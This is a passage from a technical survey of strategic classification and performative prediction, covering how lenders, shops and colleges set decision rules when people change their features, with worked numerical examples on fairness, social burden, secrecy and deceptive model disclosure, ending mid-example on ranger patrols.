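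Banks usually lose more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan, which makes them more cautious. Liu and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption, a bank that maximises its profit never lowers a group's average score. But rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group can lower its average score. Suppose a bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 3 from a default, so it lends only to people whose chance of repaying is at least 75%. Suppose also that in a small disadvantaged group, these chances are spread evenly between 20% and 80%.

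| Share of the group that gets loans | Lowest chance of repaying among borrowers | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (highest profit) | 75% | +1.35 |
| 22% (highest average score) | 67% | +2.22 |
| 44% | 53% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | −1.25 |

If the bank lends to half of the majority and must lend to both groups at the same rate, it also lends to about half of the minority. The minority's average score then falls, whereas it would have risen if the bank had simply maximised profit. A smaller increase in lending would have helped. Liu and colleagues found that requiring equal lending rates among people who would repay can also raise or lower the average, but in some cases it avoids a decline that equal overall rates would cause. Experiments with credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory, although the researchers had to assume how much scores would change.

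These results do not imply that a bank should ignore fairness. If the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays, fairness rules cause harm in fewer cases. Liu and colleagues also suggest directly targeting the group's average score while limiting how much profit the bank loses. In the table, this would mean moving from 8% towards 22%.

The model assumes that being refused a loan does not change a person's score on average. Even so, the gap between the two groups tends to grow if wrongful refusals are more common in one of them. The model also requires the bank to know Δ. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) instead uses records of what happened to people after an existing classifier's predictions. A lender with a strict cutoff would still have no records of how a loan affects people far below it.

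## What is the best rule when people change their features to obtain a decision?

The methods for outcome performativity assume that people's features stay fixed. If people change their features to obtain a loan or a college place, the institution has to choose its rule knowing that the rule will change the features it sees.

### The best-response model

*Strategic Classification* (2015) introduced the standard model, a game in which a "Jury" publishes a rule and a "Contestant" reacts to it. In the notation of later work, f(x) is 1 if the rule accepts a person with features x and 0 if it doesn't. The person then changes x to whichever x′ maximises

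f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c is the cost of the change, in units of what acceptance is worth to the person. This choice is the person's best response. People whom the rule already accepts do nothing. Others change their features only if they can gain acceptance at a cost below 1.

If the rule is a cutoff on a score, and the cost of raising the score depends only on the size of the increase, there is a largest increase worth making. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that people within that distance below the cutoff raise their scores exactly to it, and everyone else's score stays the same. The applicants in the earlier lender example, who could raise their scores by up to 0.1, behave this way if each increase of 0.01 costs a tenth of what the loan is worth to them.

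An institution that knows this distance can add it to the cutoff, as the lender does by moving from 0.50 to 0.60. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) shows that, in principle, such a correction removes any effect of strategic responses on accuracy if the institution knows how far each person would raise their score. However, *Strategic Classification* proves that for general cost functions, even finding a rule that comes close to the best achievable accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. A natural class of cost functions avoids this problem.

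### Gaming and improvement

The model doesn't specify whether changing features also changes the outcome. The lender's applicants were gaming, because they raised their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose instead that, with the same effort, they raise their scores by becoming more likely to repay. The best cutoff is still 0.60, but everyone who started between 0.50 and 0.60 now repays 60% of the time, and the lender earns 0.26 per applicant. With gaming, it earns 0.25, the same as if nobody reacted. It earns more here because the applicants' effort improves repayment.

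A rule can also influence what people improve. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies scores that are weighted sums of features, where each feature takes its own amount of effort to raise by one unit. People raise only the feature that adds the most to their score per unit of effort. Suppose a test has a weight of 3 and takes 2 units of effort per point, while coursework has a weight of 2 and takes 1 unit of effort per point. Applicants will put all their effort into coursework, even though the test has the larger weight. The paper assumes that raising a feature never makes a person less qualified, which is plausible for coursework but doesn't cover false records.

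### Why treating everyone who benefits can be a mistake

Many decisions allocate a treatment, such as a discount or a training place, instead of rewarding people who are already qualified. If features are fixed, the best rule without a budget limit is to treat everyone whose features x imply a positive average treatment effect,

τ(x) = the average of y(1) − y(0) among people with features x,

where 1 stands for treatment and 0 for no treatment. Munro (2022), in *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic*, shows why this rule can fail when people choose their features. The people who show features x under one rule may not be the people who show them under another, so τ(x) depends on the rule.

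Munro gives the example of a shop that offers coupons online. Half of its customers always buy, and the shop earns $10 from each of them without a coupon and $5 with one. The other half are reluctant customers, who never buy without a coupon but buy 75% of the time with one, which earns the shop an average of $3.75 from each. The shop can't see who is reluctant, but it can see who leaves a product in the cart for a few minutes. Reluctant customers always do this. The others normally pay at once, but they can wait too if a coupon makes it worthwhile. Waiting costs each of them a different amount, spread evenly between $0 and $10, and a coupon saves them $5.

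Suppose the shop gives a coupon with probability q to people who wait and never to anyone else. A regular buyer waits if the cost is below 5q, so a share q/2 of them do. The shop's average profit per customer is then

5 + 1.875q − 1.25q².

| Chance of a coupon after waiting | Regular buyers who wait | Average gain from a coupon among people who wait | Profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $3.75 | $5.000 |
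| 50% | 25% | $2.00 | $5.625 |
| 75% | 38% | $1.36 | $5.703 |
| 100% | 50% | $0.83 | $5.625 |

If everyone who waits gets a coupon, each coupon still raises profit by $0.83 on average, so the usual rule is to give one to everyone who waits. But the shop earns slightly more, about 1.4% in this example, by refusing a quarter of these people at random. Random refusals lose some sales to reluctant customers, but they also make waiting less attractive, and the people who stop waiting are all regular buyers, on whom each coupon costs the shop $5. *Optimal Decision Making Under Strategic Behavior* (2019) also found many cases in which the best rule is random, and proved that finding the best rule is NP-hard.

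Randomising doesn't always help. In another of Munro's examples, a firm offers a product upgrade to customers who have completed a certification course. Only sophisticated customers take the course, and they are also the ones who would buy the upgrade. The offer leads more of them to take the course, which makes them easier for the firm to identify, so it should offer the upgrade to everyone who completes it. The cutoff rule meets the conditions for being optimal if the average treatment effect is positive among people who are just willing to change their features. If that effect is negative, some randomisation may be better.

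Both examples count as gaming because neither waiting nor the course changes what the treatment does for the firm. Gaming can therefore help an institution when the people it wants to treat find gaming easier or more attractive than others do.

### An experiment that compares rules

Munro proposes finding the best rule with an experiment that varies the rule itself. A standard randomised trial can't find it, because people have no reason to change their features when a coin toss decides who gets the treatment. In each round of Munro's experiment, the shop announces a rule, a new batch of customers responds, and the shop records the average profit. The shop then chooses the next rule using Bayesian optimisation, a method for maximising an unknown function with few evaluations. The method uses the results so far to estimate the profit of every possible rule, along with the uncertainty of each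 estimate, and picks a rule with a high estimate, high uncertainty, or both.

This search requires no model of why people react and assumes only that profit varies smoothly with the rule. But the rule has a separate probability for each combination of features, so the search becomes impractical when there are many features.

Munro tested the idea with data from an online survey about mathematics, with 316 respondents in each of two waves. Respondents said how much they liked mathematics and could answer an optional algebra problem. In the second wave, a correct answer earned a $1 bonus. The share of correct answers rose from 41% to 59%. Among people who didn't like mathematics, it rose from 29% to 48%, so answers to the problem became less useful for predicting who liked the subject.

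Munro then imagined giving free calculators to people who solved the problem, with an assumed net benefit of 5 for those who like mathematics and −6 for the others. In a model fitted to the survey, the best rule gave a calculator to 64% of those who answered correctly. The experimental procedure quickly got close to this rule in simulations with 2,000 people per round. The survey supports the claim that incentives change who shows a feature, but the 64% figure depends on the assumed benefits.

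### When places are limited

In Munro's model, one customer's coupon doesn't affect another's. But when places are limited, as for the lender that could fund only 40% of applicants, the threshold depends on how everyone behaves. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) studies a college that scores applicants with fixed weights β on grades and test results and admits a fixed share of them. Each year, applicants know the weights and last year's threshold, and decide how much effort to make. The college then sets this year's threshold to fill its places. A threshold s is an equilibrium if, when applicants react to s, the college has to set s again.

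There may be no such threshold if applicants control their scores too precisely. In an illustration by Sahoo and Wager, an applicant with an ordinary score of 3 can aim for a score x with effort 0.1(x − 3)², and a place is worth an effort of 1. Suppose all applicants are like this, half get in, and luck shifts each score randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3. Every applicant aims somewhat above last year's threshold to be safe, so the threshold rises each year, from 3.0 to about 5.9 after six years. By then a place is no longer worth the effort, so everyone gives up, the threshold falls back to 3.0, and the cycle repeats.

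More luck prevents this, because applicants then adjust their effort gradually. Sahoo and Wager prove that a unique equilibrium exists if the variance of the luck is above 1/(α√(2πe)), where α is the smallest curvature of any applicant's cost function. If the variance is above twice that value, the yearly adjustment also converges to the equilibrium. In the example, α is 0.2, so the two thresholds are about 1.2 and 2.4, but the variance is 0.09.

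The college wants the weights that give the best average outcome V once the threshold has settled. Its policy gradient, the rate at which V changes with the weights, has two parts:

dV/dβ = ∂V/∂β + (∂V/∂s)(ds/dβ).

The first term, the model gradient, is the effect of scoring people differently and of their response to the new weights, with the threshold held fixed. The second term, the equilibrium gradient, is the effect of the change in the threshold that the new weights cause.

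Sahoo and Wager estimate both parts by making small random changes for each applicant. The college tells each applicant that it will use slightly different weights for them and will add a small bonus or penalty to their score. These changes average out to zero, so they barely disturb the equilibrium. Regressing outcomes on the changes gives the effects of the weights and the threshold on V. The effect of the weights on the threshold is

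ds/dβ = A/(p − B).

Here A is the rate at which a larger weight increases the share of applicants above the current threshold, and p is the density of applicants at the threshold. B is the rate at which that share increases when people react to a higher threshold. Suppose p = 0.5 and B = 0.1, and a change in the weights would put another 2% of applicants above the threshold. If people didn't react to the threshold, it would have to rise by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 to keep the number of places the same. Because a higher threshold makes people try harder, it has to rise by 0.02/(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.05.

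Sahoo and Wager tested the method in simulations based on 14,915 students from a US survey that began in 1988. They assumed that test scores were equally easy for everyone to raise and that grades were easier to raise for students from richer families. The simulated college admitted 30% of applicants. When the goal was to maximise the time that admitted students later spent enrolled, the method averaged 5.95 months per applicant. The average was 5.10 months for a version that did not account for the moving threshold, and 4.02 months for a method that left out strategic behaviour altogether.

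The best rule depended on the goal. The rule for maximising enrolment favoured richer students, who tended to stay enrolled longer. When the goal was to admit poorer students, the best rule gave grades a negative weight. In both cases, students' efforts changed who got in but not how they would do afterwards.

### Learning a rule that encourages improvement

Chen, Chen and Li (2024), in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, consider people who change their outcomes as well as their features. A loan applicant might sell risky shares and hold more cash, which raises a credit rating and also makes default less likely. Their method can handle policies with many parameters because it makes two assumptions about how people react:

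- People can change only a few features, and these take a small number of values, such as ten credit levels.
- People look only at the chance of approval that each of these values would give them, and their other features affect their choice only through these chances.

If there are ten credit levels, a policy matters to an applicant only through ten probabilities, one for each level, even if the policy is a neural network with thousands of parameters. So the lender can learn how people react by training an ordinary classifier that takes these probabilities as input and predicts which level an applicant will choose. Every applicant provides a training example, whereas Munro's experiment gets one profit figure from each round.

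The method starts with a warm-up period, in which the lender improves its policy as if nobody reacted and collects data on what people do. It then trains the classifier and follows the gradient

average of [∇π(x)·τ(x) + π(x)·τ(x)·∇log p(x)],

where π(x) is the chance of approval, τ(x) the gain from approving someone with features x, p(x) how common those features are under the policy, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The first term raises the chance of approval where lending is profitable. The other term makes profitable features more common, and the classifier supplies the estimate of p that it needs.

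Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient approaches zero as the number of rounds and the data per round grow. The proof assumes that the policy's value is concave in its parameters, that reactions vary smoothly with the chances of approval, and that each feature value always has some minimum share of people. Perfect best responses change abruptly, which violates the smoothness assumption, but the method still worked in simulations where people behaved this way.

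In a fully synthetic test with five levels and 20 fixed features, the learned policy achieved a value of 5.23, against 2.92 for the usual rule of treating everyone with a positive effect. About 74% of people changed their feature under the learned policy, compared with 38% under the usual rule. In another test, which used 307,508 real loan records with simulated reactions, the learned policy produced average revenue per application of about 351,000 in the units of the loan amounts, compared with 174,000 for the usual rule. Doubling the cost of changing levels reduced these figures to 308,000 and 171,000.

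These gains depend on real improvement. In the loan simulation, the researchers assumed that 60% of any rise in an applicant's credit rating became a real rise in the chance of repayment. If applicants only made their finances look better, a policy that encourages them to raise their ratings would approve people who were no more likely to repay than before. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that people can change only a few features becomes questionable when people cheat.

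An institution can partly create the conditions the method needs. If approval depends on which of a few score bands someone is in, applicants who react will move to the edge of a band, since going further brings no benefit.

### How far to raise a cutoff

Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, studies pure gaming and derives an exact correction for a simple case. An agency offers a credit-building programme, and applicants can change their credit records without changing what the programme would do for them. The treatment effect is linear in the features, τ(x) = b·x + d, where b is a list of weights. Changing the features from x to x′ reduces an applicant's utility by λ/2 times the squared distance between them, and every applicant values admission at 1, including those the programme would harm.

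Suppose the agency announces that it will admit everyone whose record implies an effect of at least k. An applicant whose true effect is k − g has to raise the apparent effect by g. The cheapest way is to change the features in proportion to their weights, which requires moving a distance of g/‖b‖, where ‖b‖ is the length of b. This costs

(λ/2)(g/‖b‖)².

The change is worthwhile if it costs at most 1, which means that g is at most

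ρ = ‖b‖√(2/λ).

Everyone with a true effect of at least k − ρ therefore gets in. If the cost of changing features falls to a quarter, ρ doubles. When everyone has the same costs, the agency can announce k = ρ, and exactly the people with a true effect of at least zero get in.

Raising the cutoff works perfectly for Bong's agency because it can demand a larger change, which only people with larger true effects will find worthwhile. Munro's shop needed a lottery because it sees only whether people waited, and so can't demand more of those who did.

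One cutoff is no longer enough if the cost of changing features differs between groups. Suppose ρ is 0.90 in a low-cost group and 0.35 in a high-cost group. Since ρ depends on the square root of cost, the same change costs the second group about 6.6 times as much.

| Announced cutoff | Effective cutoff, low-cost group | Effective cutoff, high-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | −0.35 |
| 0.35 | −0.55 | 0 |
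| 0.625 | −0.275 | 0.275 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.55 |

The lowest common cutoff that keeps out everyone the programme would harm is 0.90. But it gives the high-cost group an effective cutoff of 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. People in that group whose benefit is between 0 and 0.55 stay out, while people in the other group with the same benefit get in. Announcing 0.35 to the high-cost group and 0.90 to the other would give both an effective cutoff of 0, but as Bong notes, laws or institutions may restrict rules that differ by group.

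Bong also simulated three groups with ρ values of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35, in which the best possible average benefit was about 0.298. With no correction, the programme achieved 0.163 and admitted 87% of people. A common cutoff of 0.77 achieved 0.285, and the safe cutoff of 0.90 achieved 0.283. Although these benefits are almost the same, the average loss in the worst-off group was 0.044 with the 0.77 cutoff and 0.073 with the safe one. A cutoff of about 0.63 reduced that loss to 0.027, with a slightly lower average benefit of 0.277.

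The correction requires the agency to know how hard it is for people to change their records, or to estimate ρ by observing who manages to meet an announced rule. An estimate made under one rule may not apply to another. The correction also assumes that a better credit record never changes how much a person benefits from the programme. It counts only the benefits of treatment, not the effort people spend changing their records.

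### The burden on people who deserve to be accepted

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this effort directly. It defines the social burden of a rule as the least effort each person with a good outcome would need to be accepted, averaged over all such people. For the lender, these are the applicants who would repay. The burden is 0.42 times the value of a loan at a cutoff of 0.50, and 0.72 times at the most profitable cutoff, 0.60. These averages include people for whom the loan isn't worth the effort.

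Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict is general when reaching a higher likelihood of a good outcome is always harder. Any cutoff that is more accurate than the one that ignores strategic behaviour must increase the social burden. They suggest that institutions choose a cutoff between the one that ignores strategic behaviour and the most accurate one, depending on what is at stake. An aid organisation, for example, might accept some gaming because disaster victims can find it very hard to prove their need.

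They also show that, under mild conditions, the stable cutoffs form an interval that ends at the optimal cutoff. The lender's stable cutoffs run from 0.55 to 0.60. A stable rule can therefore be easier on applicants than the optimal rule. At a cutoff of 0.55, the lender's burden is 0.55.

The burden often falls unequally. If two groups have the same features but one needs twice as much money or effort for every change, its burden is twice as large, so the gap between them grows whenever the cutoff rises. Burdens can also differ between groups that need the same money or effort for each change. In a set of 301,536 US credit scores, black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Milli and colleagues had to assume that raising a score by one point takes everyone the same money or effort. For every amount they tried, they calculated that a higher cutoff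 would widen the gap in burden.

Social burden counts all effort against a rule. This makes sense for gaming, which produces nothing of value to the lender. Studying for an admission test also takes effort, but some of that effort may produce useful knowledge, so a high burden is a weaker objection to a rule that leads people to improve.

### Do people respond perfectly?

Most of these results assume that people know the rule exactly and respond to it perfectly. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt argue that this is a poor model of behaviour. If people either move exactly to a cutoff or stay where they are, the data should show a spike at the cutoff and an empty gap just below it. The paper gives several examples where they don't:

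- In 2003, US lenders commonly used a credit score of 620 as the cutoff for their best rates, but the distribution of scores was smooth there.
- The review site Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which affects how many customers they get, but there was no significant jump in the number of restaurants at the rounding points.
- Scores in New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass marks, but because teachers were adjusting them during grading. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading.

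The exam case suggests that spikes appear when someone knows the cutoff and can control the score exactly, as the teachers could. The other cases are less conclusive. Lenders also use different cutoffs and other information, and a smooth distribution could mean that few people react.

Letting the difficulty of changing features vary between people doesn't remove the problem, because it affects who moves but not where they move to. Letting people respond only approximately can spread out the spike, but in the usual version they still never stop short of the cutoff, so the gap remains. In the Kenyan experiment, by contrast, people both overshot and undershot, even when they could see the rule.

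The assumption also affects which rules are stable. If all of the lender's applicants respond perfectly, retraining can settle at 0.55. Now suppose that 10% of applicants never change their scores. At a cutoff of 0.55, only people in this 10% still show scores between 0.50 and 0.55, and they are good risks, so the lender lowers the cutoff to 0.50 to include them. The other applicants then move to 0.50, retraining raises the cutoff back to 0.55 as before, and the cycle starts again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that rules with a single cutoff have no stable point if a randomly chosen share of people, however small, doesn't respond while the rest respond perfectly.

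The rule that is optimal under perfect best response can also be too strict when people behave differently. Jagadeesan and colleagues compared perfect best response with a broad class of other behaviours, in which people never spend more than acceptance is worth and never do worse when the cutoff falls. Under mild conditions, perfect best response leads to the highest optimal cutoff in this class, and so to the highest social burden. For example, if only half of the lender's applicants react, the best cutoff is 0.55. A lender that wrongly assumes everyone reacts will choose 0.60, which lowers its earnings from 0.2475 to 0.245 per applicant and raises the social burden from 0.55 to 0.72.

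### Allowing for mistakes

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model called noisy response, in which each person still weighs benefit against cost but responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. With a single cutoff θ, a person responds as if it were θ + η, where the error η is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Someone who thinks the cutoff is lower than it is will change too little and be refused, while someone who thinks it is higher will do more than necessary or give up. The errors can represent misunderstanding, poor information or limited control over one's features.

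Because people aim at different points, the population has no spike or gap, and it changes gradually with the cutoff. Moving the cutoff from θ to θ′ changes the population by at most

|θ − θ′|/(2σ)

in total variation, which is the share of people one would have to replace to turn one population into the other. With σ = 0.05, raising the cutoff by 0.01 changes at most 10% of the population. As σ approaches zero, this limit becomes useless and behaviour approaches perfect best response. Luck plays a similar role in Sahoo and Wager's college, where it also turns sudden changes in behaviour into gradual ones.

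The smoother reaction guarantees at least a locally stable cutoff, one where small adjustments bring no improvement to first order. The guarantee holds even if some people don't respond at all. In simulations, noisy response greatly reduced the swings that retraining produced under perfect best response. The optimal cutoff and the social burden also fell as the noise level σ increased.

An institution could estimate σ by asking a sample of people what they think the rule is, and estimate costs with small experiments like the one in Kenya. It could then predict reactions to many cutoffs without trying each one on the public. These predictions depend on people's errors about the rule being normally distributed with a mean of zero. If most applicants believe the rule is stricter than it is, the predictions will be systematically wrong. The model also keeps each person's true outcome fixed, so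 it covers gaming but would need an extra step to predict how much people improve.

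## What changes when people know only the decisions they have seen?

The noisy-response model assumes that people make random errors about the rule, but in practice their errors depend on the information they have. If the rule is private, people rely on past decisions about themselves and people they know, a published description or a rumour. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German platform that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, the country's secret credit-scoring algorithm.

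People learn little about the cutoff from a single decision. Suppose the lender's cutoff is 0.60 and applicants will still raise their scores by at most 0.1 to get a loan. An applicant rejected at 0.52 knows only that the cutoff is above 0.52. If a friend got a loan at 0.66, the applicant might aim for that score and give up because it is 0.14 away, although an increase of 0.08 would have been enough. Another applicant at 0.58 might also aim for 0.66 and raise their score by 0.08, four times as much as necessary.

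### Copying people who did well

*On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi, 2019) models people who don't know how a system works but can see whom it rewards. Each person looks for the role model whose features would bring them the largest gain, defined as the improvement in the system's prediction about them minus the effort of copying. They copy those features if the gain is positive and otherwise stay as they are.

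In the model, effort is how far a person rises in rank within their own group on each feature, such as study time, averaged over all features. Suppose study time is the only feature, and going from 5 to 10 hours a week would improve a student's prediction by 0.3. In one group, this takes a student from the 40th percentile to the 90th, an effort of 0.5. In another, where long hours are common, it takes a student from the 30th to the 50th, an effort of 0.2. The improvement exceeds the effort only in the second group, so only its students copy the role model, and the difference between the groups grows.

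Imitators' features cluster around those of existing people rather than immediately above a cutoff. Heidari and colleagues simulated one round of imitation with data on students' grades and measured how separated men's and women's features were before and after. Separation rose or fell depending on the predictive model and the measure of separation.

A weak fairness constraint made women's features less clustered, while a strong one made them more clustered than in the original population. Heidari and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. Women who receive better predictions have less reason to change, but they also become role models whom other women are able to copy. The simulation can't show which effect is stronger in other data sets, and the researchers did not test whether real people choose role models this way.

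### Deciding whether to become qualified

People also use other people's results to decide whether training or study is worthwhile at all. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, assume that people judge this by how the institution treats their own group. If acceptance is worth w, a person pays the cost C of becoming qualified when

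w(TPR − FPR) > C.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of a group's qualified members whom the institution accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of its unqualified members whom the institution accepts. If an employer hires qualified and unqualified people equally often, nobody has a reason to become qualified. The employer then chooses the most profitable rule given the resulting population, and people respond again.

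If one rule identifies qualified people perfectly in every group, each group reaches the highest qualification rate that w can support. The result changes when the features of qualified people differ between groups. Suppose a job is worth 0.5, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer gains 1 from a qualified hire and loses 1 from an unqualified one. Two groups of equal size take a test. Qualified people score above 0.50 in group A and above 0.70 in group B, and unqualified people score below those thresholds.

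| Employer's cutoff | Qualified in group A | Qualified in group B | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 36% | Yes |
| 0.58 | 42% | 42% | No |
| 0.70 | 30% | 50% | Yes |

At a cutoff of 0.50, the employer also hires 29% of group B's unqualified members, which gives that group less reason to qualify. At 0.70, it rejects 40% of group A's qualified members. In the balanced case, every cutoff from 0.50 to 0.70 is equally profitable, so a small change in either group's qualification rate leads the employer to choose one end of the range. Although the groups have the same costs and reward, the starting point determines which one falls behind.

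Separate cutoffs would bring both groups to 50%. Liu and colleagues prove that separate rules work whenever each group has its own perfect rule. Otherwise they can backfire, because a group's low qualification rate can lead to a rule that discourages the group further. In a simulation based on US credit scores, separate rules raised the qualification rates of white and Asian borrowers and lowered those of black and Hispanic borrowers, by less than three percentage points. The effect was much larger under some other assumptions about costs. Subsidising the cost of becoming qualified was more reliable, although large subsidies for one group sometimes lowered the rates of others.

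### Does secrecy pay?

An institution might keep its rule secret in the hope that people can't game it. Ghalme and colleagues tested this idea with a firm that designs its rule as if applicants will know it, but then keeps it secret. Each applicant sees the features of m other people and the firm's decisions about them, estimates the rule from these examples, and responds to the estimate. The "price of opacity" is the firm's error rate under secrecy minus the error rate it would have had if it had published the same rule.

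Small errors in people's estimates can be expensive for the firm. If all of the lender's applicants believe the cutoff is 0.59 when it is really 0.60, the true and believed rules disagree about only 1% of them. But everyone with a true score from 0.49 to 0.59 shows exactly 0.59 and gets no loan. People between 0.59 and 0.60 see no need to change their scores, so they get no loan either. The lender loses every good risk between 0.50 and 0.60, a tenth of all applicants, and its earnings fall from 0.25 to 0.24. If people believe the cutoff is 0.61, only those between 0.50 and 0.51 give up, and the lender loses almost nothing.

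Ghalme and colleagues prove that these errors always go against applicants. Anyone whose decision differs because of secrecy would have obtained acceptance under a published rule. Some of them are unqualified, so secrecy can also correct some of the firm's mistakes, but it can't correct more mistakes than the published rule would make. If E is the share of people whose decision changes,

price of opacity ≥ E − 2 × (error rate under the published rule).

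Secrecy therefore raises the error rate whenever E is more than twice the error rate under the published rule. But secrecy can help a firm whose rule is poorly designed. If the lender had left its cutoff at 0.50 and applicants believed it was 0.49, the bad risks who try to reach the cutoff would fall short, and earnings would rise from 0.24 to 0.25.

The researchers also ran simulations with 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few decisions, and still by about 4 points when each saw 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have succeeded under a published rule failed under the secret one. In one case based on the platform's social network, a user would have qualified without changing anything, but nearly all of the user's contacts had been turned down,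 and the user changed features in a way that led to a refusal. These figures depend on simulated responses, and the labels were the platform's own risk ratings, not repayments. The firm also doesn't know what applicants believe, so it can't allow for their errors when choosing its rule.

People with few contacts have fewer decisions to learn from. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021) finds that these differences in information lead to unequal improvement between groups, even when the institution tries to maximise average welfare. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) finds that being able to change easily can also put people at a disadvantage if they take a noisy signal of the rule at face value.

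For example, suppose each unit of a feature is worth 1, and raising it by x costs cx²/2. Someone who believes a unit is worth v raises the feature by v/c. If beliefs are right on average but have variance σ², the average net benefit is (1 − σ²)/(2c). When σ² = 0, this is 0.50 for people with c = 1 and 0.25 for people with c = 2. When σ² = 2, it is −0.50 and −0.25, so people with c = 1 now do worse, because they respond more strongly to wrong information. Avasarala and colleagues found that gaps between groups can grow without limit as noise increases, but stay bounded if people weigh the noisy information against their prior beliefs.

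### Publishing one model and using another

An institution can also publish a description that is false. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, separate the disclosed model θ_D, to which people react, from the deployed model θ_M, which the institution uses. The risk becomes

Risk(θ_M, D(θ_D)).

Every disclosed model θ_D has its own stable point. The population depends only on θ_D, so once the institution fits θ_M to the resulting data, it has no reason to change θ_M again.

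In the two-kinds example from the founding paper, the true probability was 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.25θx, where x is +1 or −1. That θ is now the disclosed one, θ_D, so the best deployed model is θ_M = 0.2 + 0.25θ_D.

| Disclosed θ | Deployed θ | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.267 | 0.267 (honest, stable) | 0.179 |
| 0.400 | 0.400 (honest, optimal) | 0.170 |
| 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.160 |
| 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.144 |

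A deceptive institution can publish the honest optimum's exaggerated predictions to steer outcomes while using accurate predictions itself. The last row shows the most extreme disclosure that still gives valid probabilities, since its prediction for people with x = +1 is already 100%. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues give a solution with a disclosed θ of 1 and a much lower error, but it would require publishing a probability of 150%.

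If the loss is strongly convex and the honest optimum isn't stable, deception provably always lowers the risk. The lender with the 0.60 cutoff would gain nothing from deception, because its optimal cutoff is stable and already earns it as much as it would if nobody reacted.

An institution that deceives people might lose customers or damage its reputation. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues represent this with a penalty on the distance between the two models. In simulations with prices and with credit data, only a strong penalty brought the models close together, and it removed much of the institution's benefit. An institution that sets its own penalty would therefore choose a weak one, so the researchers call for regulation. But their analysis assumes that people keep believing the disclosed model. Borrowers who compared its predictions with actual decisions might stop believing it, and the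 researchers leave such learning to future work.

### When both sides learn by imitation

Institutions can also learn by copying one another. In *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, Pal and Park (2026) model applicants who either study their field deeply or use AI to produce papers without understanding it. High-potential applicants produce many papers either way. Medium-potential applicants do so only with AI, and low-potential applicants have neither papers nor understanding. Recruiters see how many papers an applicant has and whether the applicant passed an interview. Applicants with understanding always pass, and others sometimes pass by luck.

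The game has five equilibria. The percentages below are for a pool in which 30% of applicants have high potential, 50% medium and 20% low, and for an interview that catches 90% of applicants who lack understanding.

| Who studies deeply | Whom recruiters hire | Share of applicants hired | Share of hires who understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 0% | – |
| High potential | Those with many papers who pass | 35% | 86% |
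| High and medium potential | Everyone who passes | 82% | 98% |
| Medium potential | Those with few papers who pass | 52% | 96% |
| Nobody | Everyone with many papers | 80% | 0% |

The last equilibrium is the only one if papers alone justify hiring someone. Otherwise, the first equilibrium always exists, however much recruiters value understanding. If nobody studies deeply, everyone who passes the interview does so by luck, so recruiters ignore the result and studying brings no reward.

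Pal and Park simulated how people might arrive at these equilibria. Applicants and recruiters mostly copied others on their own side who were doing better, and very rarely tried something new. They often settled where nobody studied deeply, even when a better equilibrium existed. Because experiments were rare, only one side changed at a time. A recruiter who started hiring people who passed would at first get only those who had passed by luck, and an applicant who started studying deeply before recruiters changed would get no job. Pal and Park suggest that faster experimentation might make coordination easier, but they did not simulate it.

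In another version, high-potential applicants who use AI produce an exceptional number of papers. When they all study deeply instead, nobody submits such a record, so recruiters lose nothing by adopting a rule of accepting one. Such rules can spread by chance, and once they do, high-potential applicants stop studying deeply. They studied deeply more often when the simulation barred recruiters from accepting these records. A department might therefore need to announce how it will treat kinds of applications it has never received.

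Whether applicants study also depends on how strict they believe the interview is. Suppose a high-potential applicant values the job at 1 and the effort of deep study at −0.2. Studying is worthwhile only if the interview catches at least 20% of those without understanding. An applicant who wrongly believes that it catches 10% won't study, however strict it really is.

### When other people know more than the institution

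People who see only an institution's decision may still know more about the situation than the institution does. Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, describe a ranger who predicts where elephants are and plans patrols accordingly. Poachers see the patrol plan but not the prediction, and in the worst case they also know where the elephants really are. The poachers don't move the elephants, so the prediction has no performative effect on the data and affects the poachers only through the plan.

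When people know only the decisions they have seen, a more accurate prediction can lead to a worse result. In an example from Handina and colleagues, a ranger patrols a reserve with nine areas. The central one is worth 3, six others are worth 1 each, and the other two are worth nothing. If poachers go to an area worth v that the ranger patrols with probability p, the ranger's payoff is v(2p − 1).

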